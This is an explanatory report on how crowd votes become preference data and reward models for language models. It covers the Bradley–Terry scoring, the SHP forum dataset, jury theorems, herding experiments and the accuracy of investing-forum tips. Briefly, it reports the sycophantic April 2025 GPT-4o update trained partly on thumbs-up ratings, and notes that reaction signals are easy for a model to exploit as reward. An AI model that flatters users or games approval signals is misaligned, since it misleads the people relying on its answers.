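# When popular answers are wrong: how crowd errors enter the preference data used to train AI models

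## How do people's votes become a training signal for a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. After this training, it is fluent and has a good deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training relies on human approval. People mark the answers they like, and the training makes similar answers more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

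Developers use people's approval as a stand-in for quality because no one has a formula that takes an answer about a sore knee or a difficult landlord and calculates how much good it would do. Lambert adds, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. This is truer of some subjects than of others. In speculative investing, relationship advice and software security, there is reason to suspect that the answer most people approve is often worse than one they pass over, and a model that learns from approval can learn the same mistake. How much of the mistake reaches the model depends partly on the steps between the vote and the model.

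### The pipeline

1. Someone gathers two or more answers to the same question. People may have written them, or language models.
2. People vote on the answers, or click on one they like.
3. The developer turns the votes into preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one question with a label for the answer that people approved more, and a collection of such pairs is called preference data.
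4. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a second model, whose only job is to give any answer a score that predicts human approval.
5. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is usually a converted language model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the standard conversion, which replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. After training on a limited set of human judgments, the model can score any number of answers that no person has read.

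OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the last step works for ChatGPT. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the average for the group of answers to that prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer is therefore reinforced if it scores above the group's average, whatever its absolute score. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how strange the text can become as training raises the scores. Best-of-N sampling skips this training and leaves the language model unchanged. It generates N answers, scores them all, and shows the user the top one.

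Developers rarely rely on one score. OpenAI says it weighs correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For the part of the reward that comes from votes, no person checks the new answers during training, and a reward model instead estimates how much people would approve of them.

### From a split vote to a score

The standard formula for step 4 is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

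P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 100 people compare two answers and 60 choose A, setting the probability of choosing A to 0.6 gives exp(−(r_A − r_B)) = 0.4/0.6, so the gap r_A − r_B is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A 75/25 split gives a gap of 1.10, and a 90/10 split gives 2.20. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

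Training finds these gaps by penalising poor predictions. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write the penalty for one pair as log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), where "good" marks the chosen answer. If the developer enters all 100 votes as separate pairs, the average penalty is 0.693 at a gap of zero, 0.673 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.927 at a gap of 2. Training therefore pulls the reward model towards a gap of 0.41, which reflects the size of the majority.

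Forum data, by contrast, usually gives each pair one label, for whichever answer has the higher total, however narrow the lead. If the label is on A, the pair doesn't record the 40 people who disagreed. For that pair alone, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at a gap of 2, and on towards zero. Other pairs in the data, where similar answers sometimes lose, limit A's score.

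The formula has no term for whether A is right. A 60/40 split could mean that A is better and 40 people clicked carelessly. This report calls such mistakes random error. They point in different directions and cancel out as votes accumulate. The split could also mean that 60 people made the same mistake, a shared error, which more votes would only reinforce. Or the hundred people may want different things from an answer, in which case nobody is mistaken. The score gap is 0.41 in all three cases, so telling them apart requires ground truth, meaning an outcome or an expert standard that does not depend on the votes.

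### Who votes, and what they see

Approval reaches developers from four main sources, and the voters are in quite different positions.

| Source | Who votes | What the voter sees | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum upvotes | Readers of a public question, mostly not the person who asked it | Several answers by other people, often with running vote totals | A vote score for each answer |
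| Arena votes | A visitor who typed the question | Two chatbot answers side by side, without the models' names | One comparison |
| Thumbs and reactions | A user in the middle of a conversation | Usually a single answer | A reaction to that answer, or silence |
| Paid annotation | A worker with written instructions | Usually two answers | A comparison, often graded by strength |

A forum answer's vote score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. These scores are attractive because hundreds of people may judge one answer at no cost to the developer. But voters see the current score when they vote, so their votes are not independent.

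Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website for comparing chatbots. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by the platform. The visitor can continue the conversation for as many turns as they like before picking a winner, declaring a draw or rejecting both answers as bad. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, so reputation cannot sway the choice. But only one person judges each comparison, and they may well have asked the question because they did not know the answer.

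Reactions inside a chat product carry much less information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of Meta's assistant can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. The team built a training set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability that a reply receives a heart. There is no second answer to compare, so the Bradley–Terry formula does not apply. The team chose hearts because they are plentiful at scale, plainly positive, and associated with users coming back; correctness was not a criterion. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

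The training signal also depends on when people vote. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often give no thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, then give one to the concrete answer at the end. A reward model that learns from those votes scores a wordy reply above a useful question.

Paid annotators cost far more. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. The workers follow long written instructions and commonly grade their preference on a five-point or eight-point scale, though developers generally reduce the grade to "A" or "B" before training. One of the larger open collections, *HelpSteer3-Preference* from the chip company NVIDIA, has just over 40,000 samples.

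Han and colleagues object to using paid annotators because they apply the researchers' rules and may not want what users want. This objection is fair on matters of taste but weaker where an answer can be wrong, because a developer can instruct and pay annotators to check answers, which isn't possible with casual users who click a heart. With any source, the chosen answer is only the best of those shown, as Lambert points out, and every answer shown may be false.

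### A forum dataset from end to end

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is an example of forum votes turned into training data. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built it for training reward models, using posts from Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. It contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair consists of a question and two replies, all written by people.

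Reddit starts every comment at a score of 1, adds the upvotes and subtracts the downvotes. Simply taking the higher score as better would mislead, because a comment that appears early collects votes before its rivals exist. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the later one. A latecomer that overtakes an earlier comment has done so with less exposure, so the lead probably reflects approval. (One line of the published selection criteria states this rule the wrong way round. The definition of the timing field, which counts the seconds from the less preferred comment to the more preferred one, settles the matter, and so does the team's own example.)

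That example, which also appears in the description of the larger successor dataset *SHP-2*, comes from the cooking forum r/askculinary. A user needs to take apart ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds, and has been using tweezers. One reply, which scored 340, suggests that a shorter soak in Pectinex, an enzyme that dissolves the tissue around citrus segments, might free the seeds. Another, posted two seconds earlier, scored 166 and says that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks. The enzyme reply is labeled as preferred, and the pair's score ratio, the higher score divided by the lower, is about 2.05.

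The label looks sensible because the enzyme reply at least addresses the question. But its writer was guessing, and 340 points do not show that the method works. The scores of 340 and 166 are also not the kind of 67/33 split that the Bradley–Terry formula describes, because readers could vote for both comments or neither. The comments were posted two seconds apart, so the timing rule has nothing to correct.

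The team also limited SHP to unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. They started with each forum's 1,000 top-scoring posts and added similar ones, up to 7,500 posts per forum. They read at most 50 comments per post, which allows up to 1,225 pairs per question. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, so if readers vote a correct answer below 2, it does not appear in SHP, even as the losing half of a pair.

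A reward model (FLAN-T5-xl, about three billion parameters) trained on all of SHP picks the higher-scoring comment in 72 to 73% of unseen pairs, and in 65 to 80% on individual forums. Guessing would give 50%. The Stanford team suggest training on pairs with a large score ratio. On r/askculinary, a cut-off of 2, with no more than five pairs from any one post, raised accuracy on most test pairs. Accuracy in both results means agreement with Reddit's voters, and a large ratio is evidence of a firm majority, which can still be wrong.

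The team warn that the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one and that most comments cite no source. They name r/askhistorians as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but it supplies only 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the total. They also warn that visible scores influence later voters, an effect known as herding, so independent votes might have produced different labels. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking.

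The choice of forums matters just as much to anyone using SHP as evidence about bad popular advice. The team looked for subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, where posts ask a question, readers value replies for their helpfulness, and replies rest on something more objective than personal experience. Popular answers in such forums have a better than usual chance of being right. The largest contributors are r/askengineers (62,888 pairs), r/askculinary (50,367), r/askbaking (47,647) and r/changemyview (41,646). The closest to high-stakes personal advice are r/legaladvice (23,287) and r/askdocs (7,219), where people ask medical questions. None of the 18 subreddits is about investing or relationships, and the preference for objectivity made relationship forums especially unlikely to be chosen.

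SHP-2 partly fills the gap. It has 4.8 million pairs from 129 forums, 70 on Reddit and 59 on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with stricter moderation. It includes r/stocks and Stack Exchange's personal finance site, along with the Bitcoin and Ethereum sites, whose questions are largely technical. It also covers software security through r/asknetsec and Stack Exchange's security site, but it still has no forum for relationship advice. Its makers also included Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, reasoning that readers there downvote answers more for being inaccurate than for being unpleasant. An outside check on the answers could test this assumption.

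### What developers have disclosed

Researchers used forum votes for this kind of training before SHP existed. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first trained their reward models on public data so that they would need fewer expensive human comparisons. They used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the text after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism counted as better than the text before. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 7 and 8 upvotes both score 3, so they cannot form a pair, while answers with 7 and 15 can. The asker's acceptance counts for about as much as a doubling of the votes.

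Askell and colleagues used a simpler rule for Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one. They used only subreddits whose quality they trusted, including r/relationship_advice and r/personalfinance. So in 2021, researchers were training reward models on votes about the kind of advice that SHP leaves out.

The preliminary round helped most when few human comparisons were available afterwards. It helped more when the team replaced the forum's ranking with a simpler task, in which the model learned only to label one answer "good" and the other "bad". With 500 later pairs, the simpler version did about five points better. The team's explanation is that a model that has learned a forum's detailed ranking may have to unlearn it when the next task requires a different ranking.

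Wang and colleagues, most of them on the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, repeated the idea in 2025 on a larger scale. They first trained on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Stack Exchange gave the best results on every benchmark they tried, so they built about 15 million pairs from it, each consisting of two answers with different vote scores. They then took the model trained on these pairs and trained it further on Alibaba's own preference data to make a reward model for the company's internal RLHF pipeline. In a test on the model QwQ-32B, the in-house score for code rose from 56.6 to 64.5 and the score for open questions from 70.3 to 71.4. This is the clearest public case of forum votes being used in a major developer's pipeline, though it is unclear whether a released model went through it.

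The best evidence that Arena votes are used in training comes from NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of its open models, describes an RLHF stage that used a large reward model to improve performance in chat. Featherless AI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM* (2025) describes an NVIDIA reward model built for that purpose. According to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603*, the training data for a later version includes samples from HelpSteer3 and from a public set of 140,000 Arena preferences. The earlier version plausibly used the same votes, but this is a guess.

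Arena can also shape models without any training on its votes, because picking the variant that voters like best selects for approval. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best performer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes this finding as a sign that such leaderboards measure how persuasive models are to typical users.

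*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first post on a troubled update to ChatGPT, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals the company uses to train its models. In that April 2025 update, OpenAI had added the ratings as an extra reward signal. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tended to endorse whatever the user believed or wanted to hear. Meta's teams have differed on whether to include user reactions in the reward. Han and colleagues put the heart signal directly into the reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. *CharacterFlywheel* used such signals only to help rank candidate answers from which the model would later learn, because the team judged them too easy to exploit as a direct reward.

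Votes matter more in some subjects than in others. Wang and colleagues note that developers now reward mathematics and code largely by rule, for instance by checking the final answer, and increasingly check factual claims by looking them up. They consider reward models still indispensable where no one can write an accurate rule. Popular mistakes in arithmetic are therefore checked at some point in training, while popular mistakes about whether to forgive a partner probably are not. Rule-based checks can also miss errors, since code that passes its tests can still be insecure.

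The proportions are not public. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, which would make public votes the smaller source. He also writes that the balance between human preferences and those generated by other AI models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

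## When does adding more votes make the answer worse?

Developers who train on votes rely on the old idea that a crowd knows more than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet expressed it mathematically in 1785. His jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains in detail, concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p. Voters are also independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, the probability approaches 0 as the group grows, and no group does better than a single voter.

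With 101 voters, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k) for k from 51 to 101, where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The table gives the result for several group sizes.

| Independent voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.49 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 49% | 40% |
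| 11 | 75% | 53% | 47% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 42% | 2% |
| 10,001 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Even a very slight tendency, one percentage point either side of a coin toss, decides the outcome if enough people vote.

If the only errors are random ones, such as careless clicks, each voter might have a 60% chance of choosing the right answer, and a developer who doubts a label can probably improve it by collecting more votes. If most readers believe the same false thing, that chance might be 40%, and more votes make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. More votes do make the Bradley–Terry score gap a more precise measure of what voters prefer, but not of which answer is right. The margin of error on a 60% share is about ten percentage points with 100 votes and about one point with 10,000.

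Extra votes can also make the majority less accurate when voters differ in skill. If one person is right 90% of the time, and two people who are right 60% of the time join in, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. With a hundred such newcomers, the majority is right 98% of the time. The damage is temporary if the newcomers are all better than guessing by the same margin. But if each new voter is closer to guessing than the last, the majority's accuracy can fall as low as 50%. Something similar could happen when a specialist thread becomes popular with the general public.

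### Voters who are wrong together

Votes may not be independent even when people vote in secret. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who have read the same article, learned the same rule of thumb or met the same misleading evidence tend to be right or wrong together. An authority can have this effect too. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) found experimentally that hearing an expert's opinion can help or harm a group that decides by majority. The expert may know more than any one voter, but if all the voters defer to the expert, their majority is only as accurate as the expert.

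Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if two voters are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When every pair of voters has the same correlation, n votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would move if the vote were repeated with new voters. For n independent votes it is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single vote. A correlation of ρ between votes multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each vote tends to move with the other n − 1. Setting the result equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent votes, and solving for m gives the formula. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 votes are worth about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 or even a million are worth about 10, because m can never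 exceed 1/ρ.

An invented example shows where the correlation comes from. On 80% of questions, each voter has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20%, something misleads people and the chance drops to 20%. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time. The voters don't copy each other, but the correlation between any two of them is about 0.17 because they do badly on the same questions. A crowd of 101 gets nearly all of the ordinary questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 80%, as does a crowd of a million.

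Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. They assume that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger groups then do better on average, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral. In the example, a developer who checked the crowd against all the questions at once would see that voting had raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, but not that it had lowered accuracy on the misleading questions from 20% to almost zero. A forum's good overall record is therefore weak evidence that its answers on any one subject are reliable.

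### Votes that follow earlier votes

Forum readers usually see how others have voted, which adds another source of dependence. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured the effect on a news-discussion site similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the team took 101,281 new comments over five months and randomly gave 4,049 an upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone. The artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote positively and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average.

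The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added more downvotes, but others upvoted the comment because its score seemed unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final ratings. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the artificial votes led more people to vote. They also changed the proportion of upvotes cast by the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

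According to MIT News, the team found positive herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, entertainment or general news. The results are mixed for investment and security advice, and they are tentative because dividing 4,049 upvoted comments among seven topics leaves small groups in which a real effect could be missed.

An average boost of 25% is enough to reverse a preference pair whose comments would have scored 10 and 11, but not one whose comments would have scored 10 and 20. This supports using pairs with a large score ratio, as the Stanford team suggested for SHP. SHP's timing rule helps less here because it corrects for how long a comment was visible rather than for a lucky first vote.

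*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports a similar experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes, a program selected the newest post and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with equal odds. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. An upvote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. Most posts finished with 2 points or fewer whatever the program did, so the effect was concentrated among higher-scoring posts.

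Glenski and Weninger's companion experiment on comments found nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues had found. A downvote cut the average final score by 37%, while an upvote did not raise it significantly. Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains the difference. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200, so one early downvote can hide a comment in a busy thread. The site in the earlier experiment listed comments by date, so readers could still find downvoted comments and vote them back up.

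This explanation is plausible, but the sizes of the comment groups differ by far more than chance would produce. With equal odds of assignment, each group should have about 32,200 comments, give or take a few hundred. The actual groups have 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted comments and 28,952 controls. (The paper also gives two different totals, 96,486 and 128,316.) Either the assignment was uneven or comments dropped out of the data unevenly, so the 37% figure is less reliable than the results for posts, where the groups match.

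Later work supports the broad finding that visible popularity changes what people choose. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download unfamiliar songs, and showing the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) replicated this with computer-generated pictures of hybrid animals. The effect is harder to isolate on an ordinary forum, because the highest-scoring answer is usually also at the top of the page. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) uses a statistical method to estimate the effects of score and position jointly, and cites earlier work in which social signals affected popularity about half as much as position and content did.

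None of these experiments tested whether the popular item was correct. Herding can lift a good comment as easily as a bad one, and *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that crowds usually recover when it lifts a bad one, because an inferior option keeps its lead only if new voters choose it at least as often as earlier voters did. Suppose 95% of early voters chose the worse option, but only 15% of people would choose it on their own. If the next group's share falls halfway between those figures, 55% of them choose it. This lowers the option's overall share, which weakens the pressure on the group after that, and the better option eventually takes the lead.

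The evidence for this is fairly good. Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments that had given an inferior option a head start, and in each the better option was gaining support. One was Solomon Asch's 1950s study, in which actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. People agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% once a single person had disagreed with them. In a new experiment with longer sequences of voters, the better option came to dominate in every trial.

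But van de Rijt defines the better option as the one that at least half of people would choose without social influence, which need not be the correct one. A crowd that corrects itself in this sense returns to the answer its majority would have chosen independently, even if that answer is wrong. He also assumes that unpopular options are as easy to find as popular ones, but a site that sorts answers by score makes unpopular answers harder to find.

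Difficult questions are another exception. The European University Institute's summary *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020) describes experiments by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt in which groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions. When people voted one after another and could see the earlier votes, individual votes became more accurate on average, but majorities were wrong more often. *Appendix to “Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd”*, by Frey and van de Rijt, lists the results for 25 of the questions by session. In one session the majority was right on 17 questions with visible votes and on 24 with independent votes. Independent voting did better in every session but one, which was a tie. Frey and van de Rijt then ran an online version with 100 people per question. The crowd eventually corrected an early mistake on easy questions, but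 on difficult ones a wrong early majority remained after 100 votes.

### Why confidence does not rescue the vote

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to voters who are sure of their answer. This works if people are surer when they are right, and in most studies they are. Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, suspected that this is because people are surer when they agree with the majority, and the majority is usually right.

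In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 students 105 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, deliberately including many misleading ones. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. At least 28 of the 41 students chose the correct answer on 35 questions, and at least 28 chose the wrong answer on 13. If everyone had guessed at random, only one or two questions would have had a wrong majority that large.

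Koriat then calculated, for each student, the correlation between confidence and correctness. It averaged +0.47 on the questions the majority got right and −0.24 on those the majority got wrong. On the 13 misleading questions, the students were correct 23% of the time but 69% confident on average. Students with above-average scores on the whole test showed the same pattern as the rest, so selecting voters with high overall scores would not have removed the problem.

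Koriat's explanation is that people judge an answer by how quickly it comes to mind and how consistently their thoughts point to it. If a question brings the same misleading clue to most people's minds, most of them will choose the wrong answer and feel certain about it. The students did choose wrong answers faster than correct ones on the misleading questions, and correct answers faster on the ordinary questions.

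The result has held up well. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) covers 16 experiments, five of them from other researchers' publications, on subjects including line lengths, memory for sentences and geography. For one question, people had to choose whether Toronto or Venice is further north (Venice is). In all 16 experiments, people were more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones on ordinary items, and the reverse was true on misleading items.

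Confidence favors the majority's answer less strongly when the majority is wrong. Koriat matched the 13 misleading questions with 13 ordinary ones on which the majority was about as large. Students were 15.8 percentage points more confident in the majority's answer than in the minority's on the ordinary questions, but only 4.8 points more confident on the misleading ones. Weighting votes by confidence would therefore still enlarge a wrong majority, but only slightly. The surprisingly popular rule is meant to avoid this by using voters' predictions of how other people will vote instead of their confidence.

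Koriat's work also gives a reason not to expect misleading questions everywhere. He had to search for questions that most people get wrong, and he remarks that a large set of them is hard to assemble. When he drew questions at random, asking which of two European countries has the larger population or area, people were right nearly 80% of the time. Misleading questions may be more common in investing, relationships and security than in geography, but that claim needs evidence from each subject.

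### When is a crowd systematically wrong?

A popular answer that turned out badly proves very little. To say that a crowd is systematically wrong about a subject, three things need to be true:

1. There is a ground truth that does not depend on the votes.
2. The error has a stable direction.
3. A better answer was available to the voters.

Jury theorems also need something like the first condition, since they assume that the correct option is fixed before anyone votes. This condition is easy to break by accident. If thousands of people upvote a tip to buy a small company's shares and then buy them, the price may rise because of the votes, and the rise is no evidence that the tip was sound. Similarly, if experts can see the scores while they grade the answers, the votes may influence their grades, which are then not an independent standard.

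A crowd's errors have a stable direction if a new set of voters would make the same mistake, or if the mistakes across many questions lean the same way, for instance towards riskier investments. Even a crowd that is right 60% of the time gives many wrong answers, so finding some afterwards doesn't show that its errors have a stable direction. Herding makes this harder to judge. If an early upvote put a bad answer on top, the crowd might have chosen differently on another day, and the error is weak evidence of what its members believe. The best evidence of a stable direction is a successful prediction, made before the votes are counted, of which way the crowd will go wrong.

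The third condition matters because every answer shown to voters may be false, and they may still have picked the least harmful one. It must also have been possible to recognise the better answer from what people could have known when they voted. A sensible investment can lose money, and a jury can weigh misleading evidence perfectly and still convict an innocent person. Because good judgment can still lead to a bad outcome, the comparison has to cover many cases.

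Disagreement about values usually fails the first condition. If 60 people would advise a friend to leave a dull but kind partner and 40 would not, there may be no fact that makes either side mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers, and that political questions are often not stated exactly. Voters may be judging who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a correct answer to one question can be incorrect for the other. Relationship advice is ambiguous in the same way, because there is no agreed standard for answering "Should I leave?" Researchers can check the answer to a narrower question, such as "Will I be glad a year from now that I left?", at least for people who did leave.

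A different problem arises when voters are not judging correctness. Readers who give a joke 2,000 points and a correct explanation 200 may know which one is true. If so, they have made no error about the subject and Condorcet's p does not apply to their votes, but the preference pair still records the joke as the better answer. More votes do not fix this, but asking a clearer question might. A researcher can show new readers the same two answers without the scores and ask which is correct. If most choose the explanation, the original votes were probably rewarding something else, such as humour. If most still choose the joke, they are wrong about the subject. SHP contains only the scores, so a researcher would have to recruit readers for this check.

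## Do popular investment tips lose money?

Stock tips are easier to check than most advice because anyone can compare a predicted rise with the share's price a few weeks later. Several teams have tested tips from large investing forums this way, and their findings differ more than the poor reputation of online stock-pickers would suggest.

### How to tell whether a tip was good

A rising price doesn't show that a tip was good, because most shares rise when the whole market does. Economists therefore calculate an abnormal return, which is the share's actual return minus the return expected from its exposure to common risks. Suppose a share usually moves one and a half times as far as the market. If the market rises 4%, the share should rise about 6%. If the share rises only 5%, its abnormal return is about −1%. A tipster's alpha is the average abnormal return from following their tips.

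A tip can fail this test and still make money. The owner of the share in the example gained 5%, but the same risk would normally have earned 6%. The result also depends on which risks the researcher adjusts for. The simplest method adjusts only for market risk. The Fama–French five-factor model also adjusts for the company's size, its share price relative to its accounting value, its profitability and how heavily it invests.

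One month of returns provides almost no evidence about which of two tips deserved the votes, because returns are so noisy. Suppose one tip is truly better than another by 1% a month, and the abnormal return of a single share has a standard deviation of 10% a month (both figures are invented). The difference between the two returns then has a standard deviation of about 14%, so the better tip comes out ahead in only about 53% of months. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only with around 800 independent pairs of tips.

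Returns over several months are a fairer test of a tip than returns over a few days, because a price pushed up by the tip's popularity tends to fall back later. But returns over longer periods are also noisier. Company earnings are a useful second check, since buying a share does not raise the company's profits.

### Skill and followers on StockTwits

StockTwits is a social media site where investors post short messages about particular shares. It has over six million registered users, most of whom read more than they write. In *Finfluencers*, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 million posts by more than 29,000 of the site's active posters, whom they call "finfluencers" (financial influencers). Bloomberg, a financial data company, labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative about the share. About three quarters were neutral.

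The team combined each person's posts about a share on a given day into one score between −1 and 1, then multiplied it by the share's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days, roughly a month. The result is positive if the poster was optimistic and the share did better than expected for its risks, or if the poster was pessimistic and it did worse. A poster's measured alpha is the average of these results. Across all posters, the mean alpha was −0.67% a month and the median was −0.37%.

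Any one poster's measured alpha is unreliable, with an average standard error of 4.35 percentage points. About 19.5% of posters had statistically significant results at the 5% level, compared with the roughly 5% expected from luck alone. Some of them must have been good or bad at picking shares, rather than lucky or unlucky, but a significance test cannot identify which ones.

Kakhbod and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixture model, which treats the posters as a mix of groups. They assumed that each measured alpha is a true alpha plus luck, and that luck follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is that poster's standard error. True alpha is positive for skilled posters, exactly zero for unskilled ones and negative for those the team calls "antiskilled". Within the skilled and antiskilled groups, its size follows exponential distributions, so small values are common and large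 ones rare. The team then found the group sizes and average alphas that made the 29,475 measured alphas most likely.

| Group | Share of posters | Average true alpha per month |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, larger gains | 5.1% | +8.14% |
| Skilled, smaller gains | 23.5% | +1.49% |
| Unskilled | 16.6% | 0% |
| Antiskilled, smaller losses | 45.5% | −1.19% |
| Antiskilled, larger losses | 9.3% | −9.15% |

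In the paper's headline figures, 28% of posters are skilled, with abnormal returns of up to 2.6% a month, 17% are unskilled, and 55% are antiskilled, with abnormal returns of −2.3% a month. The Swiss Finance Institute, where one of the team holds a chair, still gave the 28% and 2.3% figures in *Finfluencers under the Microscope* (2026). The headline returns match estimates in the paper's text that differ slightly from those in its table, which work out at about +2.7% and −2.5% a month. The difference doesn't change the conclusion.

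Five in six of the antiskilled majority belong to a group that loses about 1.2% a month on average. The rest do far worse, which raises the average loss for all antiskilled posters to 2.3%. An exponential distribution also places many people close to zero. By the table's figures, more than a fifth of the larger antiskilled group lose less than 0.3% a month, and in practice nobody could tell them from the unskilled. It is therefore safer to say that most posters had no useful skill than that 55% were dependably wrong.

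The finding about followers matters more for preference data. Posters with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled. The team counted followers in February 2018, after the sample of posts had ended, so users had time to see how the advice turned out.

How often people post seems to explain most of this. A poster who wrote 1% more posts had about 0.7% more followers, and prolific posters were less likely to be skilled. Optimism worked in the same direction but more weakly. A higher share of positive posts was statistically linked to slightly more followers. If a poster went from half positive posts to all positive, the regression predicts that the probability of being skilled would fall by three percentage points and that of being antiskilled would rise by four.

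Chasing past returns, by praising shares that have just risen and criticizing those that have just fallen, helps explain why the antiskilled do badly. It doesn't explain their popularity, because return-chasers had slightly fewer followers in Kakhbod and colleagues' regressions. The researchers also suggest that users follow people who invest as they do. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the posters' habits without comparing those habits with the followers' own.

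The paper also gives a theoretical model of how such a pattern could last. In the model, people choose whom to follow partly by visibility. Advisers with more followers have more reason to post, and posting more brings them more followers. A bad adviser who gains enough from each follower can therefore overtake a good one and stay ahead.

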